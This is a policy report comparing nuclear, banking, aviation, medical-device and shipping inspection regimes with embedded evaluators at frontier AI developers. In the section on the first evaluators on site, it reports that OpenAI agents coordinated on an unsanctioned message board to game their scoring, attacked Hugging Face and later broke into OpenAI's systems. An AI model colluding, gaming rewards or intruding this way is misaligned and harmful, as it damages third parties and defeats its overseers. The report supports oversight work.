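The NRC tried out resident inspectors in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. It has long stationed at least two at each site, where they work full time as federal employees. On an ordinary day they might visit the control room, sit in on the morning meeting, read new entries in the plant's log of faults and choose a repair to examine more closely. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to cover subjects such as radiation protection.

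Section 50.70 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the plant's owner to provide a rent-free office where nobody can watch or overhear the inspectors. The owner must also give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", as long as they follow the rules on security, radiation and personal safety. Employees may not tell each other that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to, so a night shift shouldn't get warning of a visit, even though everyone at the plant knows who the resident inspectors are.

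The NRC limits resident inspectors to seven years at one plant because those who work alongside the same staff for long enough may stop asking them difficult questions.

### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked nozzles and eaten through some 15 cm of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick held back the high-pressure water inside. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant.

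There had been signs of it. Boric acid kept clogging the air coolers in the reactor building, and rust blocked the radiation monitors' filters so quickly that staff changed them every day or two instead of every month. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NRC inspectors knew of signs of leaks and corrosion but did not recognise their importance or fully pass the information on. The NRC also considered the owner a good performer, so it carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions.

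The company was partly to blame too. In 2006 its nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about the condition of the lid, and agreed to pay $28 million. But the resident inspectors already had the right to see almost any record or room. They lacked someone who knew enough about boric acid to connect a clogged filter with a hole in the reactor.

### Examiner teams at the largest banks

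In 2014, the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes how such teams work. Each year a team assesses where its bank could get into trouble and plans what to examine. The bank sends the team daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on its business and risks, and reading them takes much of the team's time. Examiners also meet people at every level, from directors to the heads of trading desks, and might ask a manager, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?"

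The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also has permanent teams. In 2012 it had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase. By January of that year, the bank was losing money on bets its London traders had made with credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts. Other traders nicknamed the man behind the bets the London Whale because his positions were so large. The losses grew sharply in the spring and eventually reached at least $6.2 billion.

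*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013) found that the face value of the portfolio's contracts had grown from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months. The unit responsible had broken its own risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. The bank left important information out of its reports to the OCC, but the OCC had also received reports showing repeated breaches and had not investigated them, and it learned from the newspapers how serious the trades were.

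According to the *New York Times*, no examiners were based in the unit that made the trades. But the Federal Reserve's inspector general found in 2014 that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had not followed up on risks it had recognised in that unit years before. In 2009 a team of examiners had recommended a thorough examination of the unit, which never happened, and knowledge of the unit was lost when staff changed. The New York Fed also failed to discuss its plans properly with the OCC, which might have done the examination instead.

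### Does closer supervision make companies safer?

Two failures can't show whether permanent teams are worth having, because the public rarely hears about the disasters they prevent. Comparing many banks is more informative, but regulators watch risky banks more closely, which can make supervision look harmful. Economists have found some ways around this bias.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares the five largest banks in each of the Federal Reserve's 12 districts with similar banks that rank lower in districts with more big banks. Supervisors spend more hours on the top five, according to records of their time. Those banks had less risky loans and suffered less in downturns, and they were no less profitable and grew no more slowly.

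Another test came in 1983, when office politics led the federal regulator of savings and loan associations, or thrifts, to move a regional office from Little Rock to Dallas. Only 11 of the 48 supervisory staff moved with it, and the number of examinations in Texas and four other southern states fell by about a third over the next year. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) found that thrifts there took more risk and failed more often than thrifts the move did not affect. Texas property prices also collapsed in the mid-1980s, which makes the failures harder to interpret than the extra risk-taking.

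Both studies measure how much attention supervisors paid, and neither compares examiners who had a desk at the bank with examiners who didn't. The closest evidence on location is *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021), which studied banks whose regulator had closed its nearby field office. Those banks paid out more cash, borrowed more and failed more often than similar banks in the same area. This suggests that distance matters, but having a field office nearby is different from having examiners work inside the bank.

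### When inspectors come to see things the company's way

The usual objection to resident inspectors is capture, in which inspectors start to serve the interests of the company they oversee. A bank examiner may hope for a job at the bank, or may come to like its staff and trust their explanations.

After the financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described staff who were afraid to speak up and deferred too much to the banks. One staff member said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." These are the impressions of people at one institution looking back at a disaster, so they are good evidence that the New York Fed had this problem but weak evidence of how common it is.

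*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) provides a better measure. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule, so the researchers could compare their ratings of the same bank. Federal supervisors lowered ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors seemed to be more lenient partly because they worried about the local economy, and the study found no sign that they were lenient in order to get jobs later. An honest inspector can therefore be too soft on a company, and stricter rules on future employment wouldn't necessarily help.

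Regulators have tried several remedies besides cooling-off periods. The OCC moves the examiner in charge of a large bank after about five years, which limits friendships but also means the team loses knowledge, as the New York Fed's did before the London Whale. A Federal Reserve committee with members from Washington and several regional Reserve Banks oversees the Fed's supervision of the largest banks, so the people who know the managers personally don't decide everything alone. Regulators can also require examiners to record why they dropped a concern. The GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) found gaps in the OCC's records of such decisions. The GAO was checking the OCC's safeguards against capture, so its findings don't show how many examiners the banks had won over.

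### The first evaluators on site

Charnock and colleagues describe METR's three-week test of Anthropic's agent monitoring in March 2026 as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The test was tiny by the standards of bank supervision, with one employee examining what METR calls a subset of the monitoring systems. METR still found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about.

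A second assessment followed an emergency. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on hacking tasks, some of which were unintentionally impossible. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board and worked together on ways to cheat. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the program that scored their work operated.

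The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the period they could investigate, which ended on 13 July and so excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The company's safeguards and how training had produced the behaviour were also out of scope.

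The assessment's account of the incident would have been much weaker if the investigators had not returned after the two days originally planned. In those two days, they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They reported that this sample was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts that it had selected more systematically. The investigators say they then substantially expanded and revised their report. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

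OpenAI did not let the investigators run the main model involved, saying it had deactivated the model and its own researchers couldn't use it either. The rule that evaluators should have the same access as employees would therefore not have helped. The investigators also could not search the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour. METR thinks investigators of such incidents need to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, and should be able to search the training data, The Decoder reports.

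The investigators praised OpenAI for inviting them while its own inquiry was still under way. They also admitted they worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They said this worry affected some judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. A resident inspector at a nuclear plant has less reason to worry about this, because the owner can't keep inspectors out.

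A permanent team might have learned of the problem before the attack, but it might not have prevented the attack. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. According to the investigators' report, several OpenAI researchers said that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. An evaluator working alongside those researchers might have heard about this two months before the attack. But the inspectors at Davis-Besse had heard about the clogged filters, and that was not enough. To prevent the attack, someone would also have had to realise that a known quirk of the models could become dangerous, and then persuade OpenAI to act on it.

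### What the companies promised and what they have done

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains models. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that the evaluators would get desks and access badges, and could publish their key findings without editorial control by Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon made a similar pledge. Ough notes that such promises don't always last, citing the "Superalignment" safety unit that OpenAI announced in 2023 and dissolved within a year.

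By early December 2026 both companies had begun. The table compares four of the assessments so far.

| Host and start | People and duration | Access | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | One METR employee for three weeks | Part of the system that monitors internal agents | Narrow subject |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research for six days | Transcripts, agents' messages, staff | Could not run the main model |
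| Anthropic, October 2026 | Six METR employees, ongoing | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Six Apollo Research employees for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and staff | Access limited to agreed questions |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports the size of the team at Anthropic. Anthropic is also working with the evaluator SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

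The heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic's research acceleration was an early test of the promise about publishing "key findings". METR could still publish its main conclusions. That fits a narrow reading of the promise, but a reader of the September announcement might have expected more.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, because OpenAI limits each evaluator's access to what its assessment needs, and an employee's access isn't limited in that way. METR, for example, will examine OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo is investigating whether models try to undermine their developer's control,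 and whether anyone would notice if they did. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the work as a pilot "towards" embedded evaluation, with "scoped rules of access".

Goodfire, by contrast, studies the internals of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. A bank cannot buy the OCC, although OCC examiners may want jobs at the banks they examine.

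### Proposals to require it by law

Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists among five principles for American legislation. A law would bind competitors that have not promised to accept them, and would also make it harder for Anthropic to change its mind.

Two Democrats and a Republican in the US House of Representatives have proposed something similar in the SAFE AI Act, which they outlined on 19 November. Their draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop models that pose a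 serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stricter rules.

The two plans would place different people inside the company. Amodei's September essay describes third-party evaluators such as METR, which already employ some of the few people able to do this work. The SAFE AI Act would use government staff, who don't depend on a developer's goodwill and could use the government's powers if the company refused to cooperate. But the government would have to recruit them first, and 18 months may not be long enough to build a team that knows a developer's systems well.

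Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. The AI Act doesn't give the Commission the power to enter a developer's offices, so a compulsory version would probably need new legislation. Most of the relevant offices are also in the United States. American audit inspectors needed the Chinese government's agreement before they could work fully in China, and EU teams might face a similar problem in the United States.

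### A desk or a right to information?

Some advocates of close supervision think a regulator mainly needs the right to any information at any time, and a team that works on one company long enough to understand it. They consider it a practical matter whether the team sits in the company's building. Nuclear inspectors need to be near pumps and valves, but almost everything at a bank is on a computer, and British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices. AI developers are more like banks in this respect.

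The history supports much of this argument. Inspectors on site at Davis-Besse and JPMorgan already had information that should have alarmed them. At Silicon Valley Bank too, examiners had found many of the problems, but the bank failed before anyone made it fix them. The studies of banks and thrifts also suggest that the amount of attention examiners give matters, wherever they work.

Security gives AI developers their own reason to prefer evaluators on site. Charnock and colleagues point out that remote evaluators may need login details that an attacker could steal, possibly gaining a way to reach the model's weights as well. When evaluators work on site, the company can provide their computers and control what leaves the building, so it may be willing to show them more. Evaluators can also more easily ask follow-up questions or notice that a system doesn't work as documented. Charnock and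 colleagues accept that embedded evaluators could in theory work remotely, with the same access as a remote employee, but they expect on-site work to be better.

Charnock and colleagues are firmer in recommending continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and extra investigations after serious incidents. Developers constantly change their models and the permissions they give to agents, so a three-week test of a monitoring system starts to go out of date as soon as the evaluator leaves. Where continuous assessment isn't yet possible, they would accept periodic reviews whose length can change depending on what evaluators find.

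A developer could fairly easily copy the banks' flow of reports. Each day it could send evaluators a list of new training runs, the number of alerts from its monitoring systems and how staff resolved them, and any new permissions for internal agents. Each week evaluators could choose a few alerts and read the full records behind them. This would give them a better chance of noticing that agents kept building message boards, and they could then go to the office to find out why. A few colleagues who never work at the company could review the alerts that the team had decided to ignore, which might catch mistakes and cases where the team had trusted the company too much.

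Placing teams the size of the Federal Reserve's at five developers would take 75 to 100 people, which is manageable for a government but large for today's evaluators. METR, for example, has six people at Anthropic. Until more people have the skills, evaluators could get the daily reports from every developer and send most of their staff to the one that worries them most.

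## Can a company's own staff make the official findings?

A regulator that is short of inspectors can let a company's employees make some official decisions about the company's products. Regulators call this delegation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has used it for more than fifty years, and two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX showed how badly it can go wrong. Frontier developers already run most of the tests of their own models for dangerous abilities, but without many of the rules that govern Boeing's staff.

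### How the FAA approves a design

Before an American manufacturer can sell a new type of airliner, the FAA must approve its design by issuing a type certificate. The process has six steps.

1. **Application.** The manufacturer describes the design. Boeing applied for the 737 MAX in June 2012.
2. **Certification basis.** The FAA settles which safety rules apply. A new version of an old aircraft can keep some older rules, so parts of the MAX had to meet only the rules of 1967, when the FAA certified the first 737.
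3. **Means of compliance.** The two sides agree how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each rule, for example by calculation or a flight test.
4. **Tests and analyses.** The manufacturer does most of this work, though FAA pilots also fly the aircraft.
5. **Findings.** For each rule, an FAA employee or someone acting for the FAA decides whether the manufacturer has shown compliance.
6. **Certificate.** The FAA approved the first MAX model in March 2017.

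FAA regulations require a manufacturer seeking certification to allow any inspection or test the agency needs to determine compliance. In practice, the FAA relies on the manufacturer for most of the test data and safety analyses. It also relies on the manufacturer to identify significant changes, according to *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform after Boeing 737* (Gates, 2021). An FAA engineer can request almost any file, but has to know that the file matters before asking for it.

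Before delivery, each individual aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

### How delegation works

Section 44702(d) of Title 49 of the US Code lets the FAA delegate the issuing of certificates, and the examinations and tests they require, to a qualified private person. The agency can withdraw the delegation whenever it sees fit.

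Large manufacturers hold an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under a programme the FAA created in 2005. The FAA authorises the company to set up a unit of its own employees who act for the agency. If a member of the unit decides that a fuel pump meets the rules, that decision counts as an official finding. Members stay on the company's payroll, and many also do ordinary engineering work for it. The FAA is supposed to delegate low-risk, well-understood items and keep the new or safety-critical ones.

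The main argument for delegation is that the people who know most about a new flight computer usually work for the company that designed it. The FAA would also struggle to replace them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, while Boeing's ODA organisation had about 1,500. By 2018, four American manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

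The review's members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. They noted that most authorities delegate, and accepted that even extensive delegation need not make aircraft less safe if the regulator stays closely involved. American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, which is at least consistent with that view.

### A system that grew during development

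The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position. In some conditions, these changes made the nose tend to rise. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

In the original design, MCAS operated only at high speed, in manoeuvres that airline pilots rarely make, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. At the software's usual rate, that movement took about nine seconds, and MCAS could then repeat it. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which its wings met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing had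 already built a safer version for a military tanker, which used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation.

In its safety analysis, Boeing classed one kind of MCAS failure as "hazardous", one step below "catastrophic". A hazardous failure must occur less than about once in 10 million flight hours. To meet that target, Boeing multiplied the chance of the failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be flying in certain conditions, so a fault that occurred once in 10,000 hours could pass. The Joint Authorities team objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests, and that using it this way was not standard practice.

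Boeing also assumed that pilots would react to a runaway stabiliser in about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". No rule specifically required Boeing to give this result to the FAA, and *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that Boeing never did, though it repeatedly cited the result in internal documents.

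### What the FAA knew about MCAS

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA had originally kept the authority to approve two safety assessments that covered MCAS, but it gave Boeing that authority for one of them in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the other because some information needed correcting, and let Boeing approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

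Different FAA offices knew different things about the redesign. The agency's flight-test staff knew that MCAS now worked at lower speeds, and Boeing says it told the FAA this many times. But the Joint Authorities team found that the certification plans and some of the safety documents still described the earlier version, so even an engineer who read them carefully would not have learned how powerful the system had become.

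The office that assessed pilot training did not know about the redesign either. Senior Boeing managers approved it on the morning of 30 March 2016. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked an official in that office to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it at the time. The transport department's inspector general blamed poor communication, both between Boeing and the FAA and within the FAA (Insurance Journal, 2020).

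Some of Boeing's delegated staff knew about the dangers. In 2013 one of them accepted a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have "a greater certification and training impact". In December 2015 another asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor. Four of them knew about the ten-second simulator result. The committee found no evidence that they told the FAA about any of this, though staying silent did not always break the rules.

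### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An extra pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches would cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The crew landed safely but did not record using the switches.

The next day, the same fault triggered MCAS more than 20 times on the same aircraft. The new crew knew nothing about MCAS, which their manuals did not describe, and lost control 13 minutes after take-off. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so. The first two faults the FAA (2021) listed in its review of the design were MCAS's reliance on one sensor and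 its repeated commands.

How much delegation contributed to this is a matter of judgment. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that closer FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. But FAA engineers working from the same outdated documents might have approved the same design. FAA managers also did not always support their own specialists, and overruled them about lightning protection on the Boeing 787.

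The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in February 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had both followed the established process. Yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. That suggests the main harm came from how little the agency was involved in the design. The FAA had a legal right to see everything, but as at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, that right was not enough.

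### Pressure on the people who sign

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed the employees who acted for the FAA. Of the more than 520 who responded, 39% said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Among those who had felt pressure, 80% had felt it more than once. Respondents blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of having two roles.

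When the House committee asked Boeing's chief executive about the survey, he said that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. That knowledge is of little use if more than a quarter feared the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions, so it cannot show how often pressure changed a finding. But employees had reason to understate the problem to their employer, so the true figure may have been higher.

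Boeing's procedures also made it harder for delegated engineers to go to the FAA. An engineer with a problem had to try to resolve it inside the unit first. The engineer could contact the FAA directly only to understand an agreed method of compliance, and had to send the unit a summary of the conversation afterward.

Replacing delegated staff with FAA employees would not remove all of this pressure. In a 2020 survey of the FAA's own aircraft certification staff, 56% thought outsiders had too much influence on the agency and that this was affecting safety. Senate Commerce Committee staff also found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

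### The 2020 reform act

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers of large airliners to give the FAA safety-critical information, even about work the agency has delegated. This includes the operation and possible failures of any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. The duty continues as the design changes, so Boeing would now have to report the move from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA can fine a manufacturer that knowingly withholds such information.

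The act also requires the FAA to check the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour, such as how quickly pilots will react, before letting company staff make the findings that depend on them. Routine tasks are exempt.

Other provisions protect the delegated staff. The FAA now approves each new member of a manufacturer's unit and assigns an FAA engineer or inspector to advise them. A supervisor who interferes with a member's work for the FAA breaks federal law and can face a civil penalty. However, Boeing's unit members still depend on the company for their salaries and promotions.

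### What has happened since

The new rules did not change Boeing quickly. World of Aviation reports that soon after the act took effect, the FAA told the company that the agency's findings about the independence of delegated staff were alarming. The FAA planned to survey all 1,400 delegated staff. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the act reported that unit members still feared retaliation for speaking up, according to AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*. The Air Current reports that the panel also credited Boeing with reorganising the unit's management in a way that left fewer opportunities for interference.

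A different kind of failure occurred on 5 January 2024, when a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that Boeing workers had removed the panel in the factory to fix some rivets and put it back without its four bolts, and that nobody had recorded the removal.

The mistake was made in building one aircraft, not in the approved design. The FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, so the agency had certified this aircraft itself. Taking final certification away from Boeing did not help in this case, because an interior wall installed earlier on the production line kept FAA inspectors from seeing that the bolts were missing.

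The FAA gave a similar reason when it let Boeing resume issuing some certificates in September 2025, saying this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. It had renewed the company's ODA for three years that May. When it let Boeing increase production in October, it said it would not change how it oversaw the factories, according to Fortune (2025).

For months, FAA inspectors and Boeing's staff issued certificates in alternate weeks. AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* reports that an eight-month review found their results comparable, and from 20 July 2026 Boeing could again certify every new 737 MAX and 787. Airways notes that this covers individual aircraft and does not mean Boeing is certifying its own designs again. The comparison is useful evidence, but Boeing's staff knew the FAA was watching them, and comparing the two groups can't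 reveal faults that both would miss.

Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021 are still listed as open, and both concern weaknesses that MCAS exposed. One is to revise the rule that lets new versions of old aircraft meet older standards instead of current ones. The other is to tighten the procedures of the office that agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual.

### Developers that test their own models

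When a frontier developer tests its own model for dangerous abilities, it usually chooses the tests, runs them, and decides whether the results cross a threshold in its own safety policy. Brundage and colleagues compare this to companies "checking their own homework".

Developers are well placed to do much of the testing because they know how to get the best performance from a model and can test dozens of checkpoints during training, whereas an outside evaluator might get a week with one or two. But testers make many choices that affect the result. Suppose a model completes a step of a cyberattack in 5% of its attempts. A tester who lets it try once will probably report a failure, while one who allows 20 attempts has a 64% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. A team under pressure to release the model could allow only one attempt without falsifying anything.

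Outsiders can check this work, as METR has done by reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. A reviewer can spot weak reasoning or a missing test. But a reviewer who can't inspect the original records or repeat some tests has to trust the company's account of what it did. An FAA engineer reading an outdated safety assessment of MCAS was in much the same position.

Evaluators can also write a test and have the developer run it. SecureBio, which specialises in evaluating biological risks, created a set of difficult virology questions that several developers have used. With this arrangement, the developer doesn't have to give outsiders access to an unreleased model, and it can't leave out a topic the evaluator considers important. But it could prepare a later model for the questions, and it still controls which version of the model takes the test, how many attempts it gets and which tools it can use.

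Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria, because an auditor who only confirms the company's results may be confirming results from the wrong test. An evaluator who supplies the test achieves part of this, but would also need to specify how to run it, receive the full records and independently repeat a sample of the test.

None of these arrangements is delegation in the legal sense, because no regulator has asked the developer's staff to act on its behalf. The table compares the developer's staff with Boeing's delegated staff.

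| Safeguard | Boeing's delegated staff | A frontier developer's own testers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The FAA sets the rules and must accept the method of showing compliance | The developer mostly sets its own thresholds and chooses its own tests |
| Appointment | The FAA approves each new member | The developer appoints whomever it likes |
| Duty to the regulator | They make findings on the FAA's behalf | They work only for the developer, though the company can face penalties for misleading a regulator |
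| Protection from pressure | Federal law forbids supervisors to interfere | California protects staff who report catastrophic risks, but has no similar ban on interference |
| Power to take over | The FAA can make any finding itself | The European Commission can run its own evaluation in some circumstances, but no American regulator can insist on one |

The missing standard is probably the most serious gap. Boeing's staff could be wrong about whether MCAS met a rule, but they couldn't change the rule, whereas an AI developer can change its own safety thresholds if its model crosses one. Regulators would also find it hard to delegate findings before deciding what those findings should cover.

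Some of the other gaps would be easier to close. A developer could name the employees responsible for its dangerous-capability tests and let them speak to outside evaluators without a manager's permission. It could also promise to report any change that might undermine an earlier result, such as giving a model new tools or letting it work for longer without supervision. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that audit findings should state the assumptions behind them and lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. Under that rule, a finding about the 0.6-degree version of MCAS would have expired when Boeing redesigned the system.

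Evaluators could also adapt the FAA's alternate weeks. The developer would run most of the tests, an evaluator would run a randomly chosen share on the same version of the model, and they would compare results. If the evaluator regularly found more dangerous abilities than the developer did, it could take over more of the testing. Close agreement would show that the developer's staff test as thoroughly as outsiders do, but both might still miss a danger that none of the tests covered.

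## Can a company choose and pay its own inspector?

The Boeing engineers who act for the FAA depend on Boeing for their salaries. An outside firm has other clients, so it depends less on any one company and can more easily be strict. But if the company picks the firm and pays its fees, the firm still has a reason to keep the company happy. Regulators have relied on such firms for decades to check medical devices in Europe and ships worldwide. A field experiment in India tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the inspector.

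### Notified bodies and classification societies

A company that wants to sell pacemakers in the EU chooses a notified body, signs a contract with it and pays its fees. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, contains rules to limit the harm this could do. A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once, and it must disclose any earlier application that it withdrew or that another body refused. Notified bodies may not sell advice to the companies they assess or tie their assessors' pay to the results. A lead auditor should normally stop auditing a manufacturer after three years. National authorities designate and monitor the notified bodies.

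The regulation requires the manufacturer to authorise all necessary audits and supply all relevant information. A notified body cannot force its way into a factory, but it can refuse, suspend or withdraw the certificate the manufacturer needs to sell the device.

Ship inspection works in much the same way. The owner picks a classification society, which surveys the hull and machinery against its own technical rules, usually every year and more thoroughly every five years. Many flag states (the countries where owners register their ships) also authorise these societies to do the safety surveys that international treaties require. An owner who keeps the surveyor out can lose the ship's classification, and usually its insurance as well.

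### What TÜV Rheinland did not test

In 1997 Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, hired the German company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. TÜV reviewed PIP's quality system and its design file, which listed an approved medical silicone. PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never tested an implant or examined the company's business records. French officials discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports of ruptured implants. By then several hundred thousand women had PIP implants.

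One of these women, Elisabeth Schmitt, received her implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. Scottish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity* reports that she sued TÜV because PIP was insolvent. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's court whether a notified body had a general duty to examine devices, read business records or visit without warning, according to Henderson Chambers' *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland* (2017).

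The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2017 that the law then in force imposed no such general duty. A notified body had to act only when it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left the question of when patients could claim damages to national law, and Schmitt lost her case in Germany that June.

This rule is weak because an inspector who never tests the product is unlikely to find the evidence that would oblige it to test. The FDA gave a partial warning in 2000, when it inspected the same factory and published a letter criticising how PIP made its saline implants, which were a different product.

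French courts took longer and issued conflicting rulings. A court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that ruling in 2015, and France's highest civil court set the reversal aside in 2018. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris again found TÜV negligent. TÜV has always maintained that PIP deceived it too. The women's lawyers argued that PIP's purchase records would have shown that it bought far too little approved silicone for the number of implants it sold. Nuclear inspectors make the same kind of comparison with uranium.

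The Medical Device Regulation now requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test a sample of devices or material from the production line during the visit. Nobody has shown that TÜV ignored a problem to keep PIP's business, but a notified body that competes for clients has little reason to add costly tests that the law doesn't require and its rivals don't perform.

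### The *Erika* and the *Prestige*

The *Erika*, a 24-year-old tanker registered in Malta, broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The Italian classification society RINA had certified the ship. About three weeks before the accident, a RINA surveyor had found corrosion in some of the ballast tanks. He let the ship sail on condition that the owner have the steel's thickness measured by the end of January.

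In November 2002 another old tanker, the *Prestige*, broke up off north-western Spain and released more than 60,000 tonnes of oil. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) had confirmed the ship's classification after a yearly survey that May.

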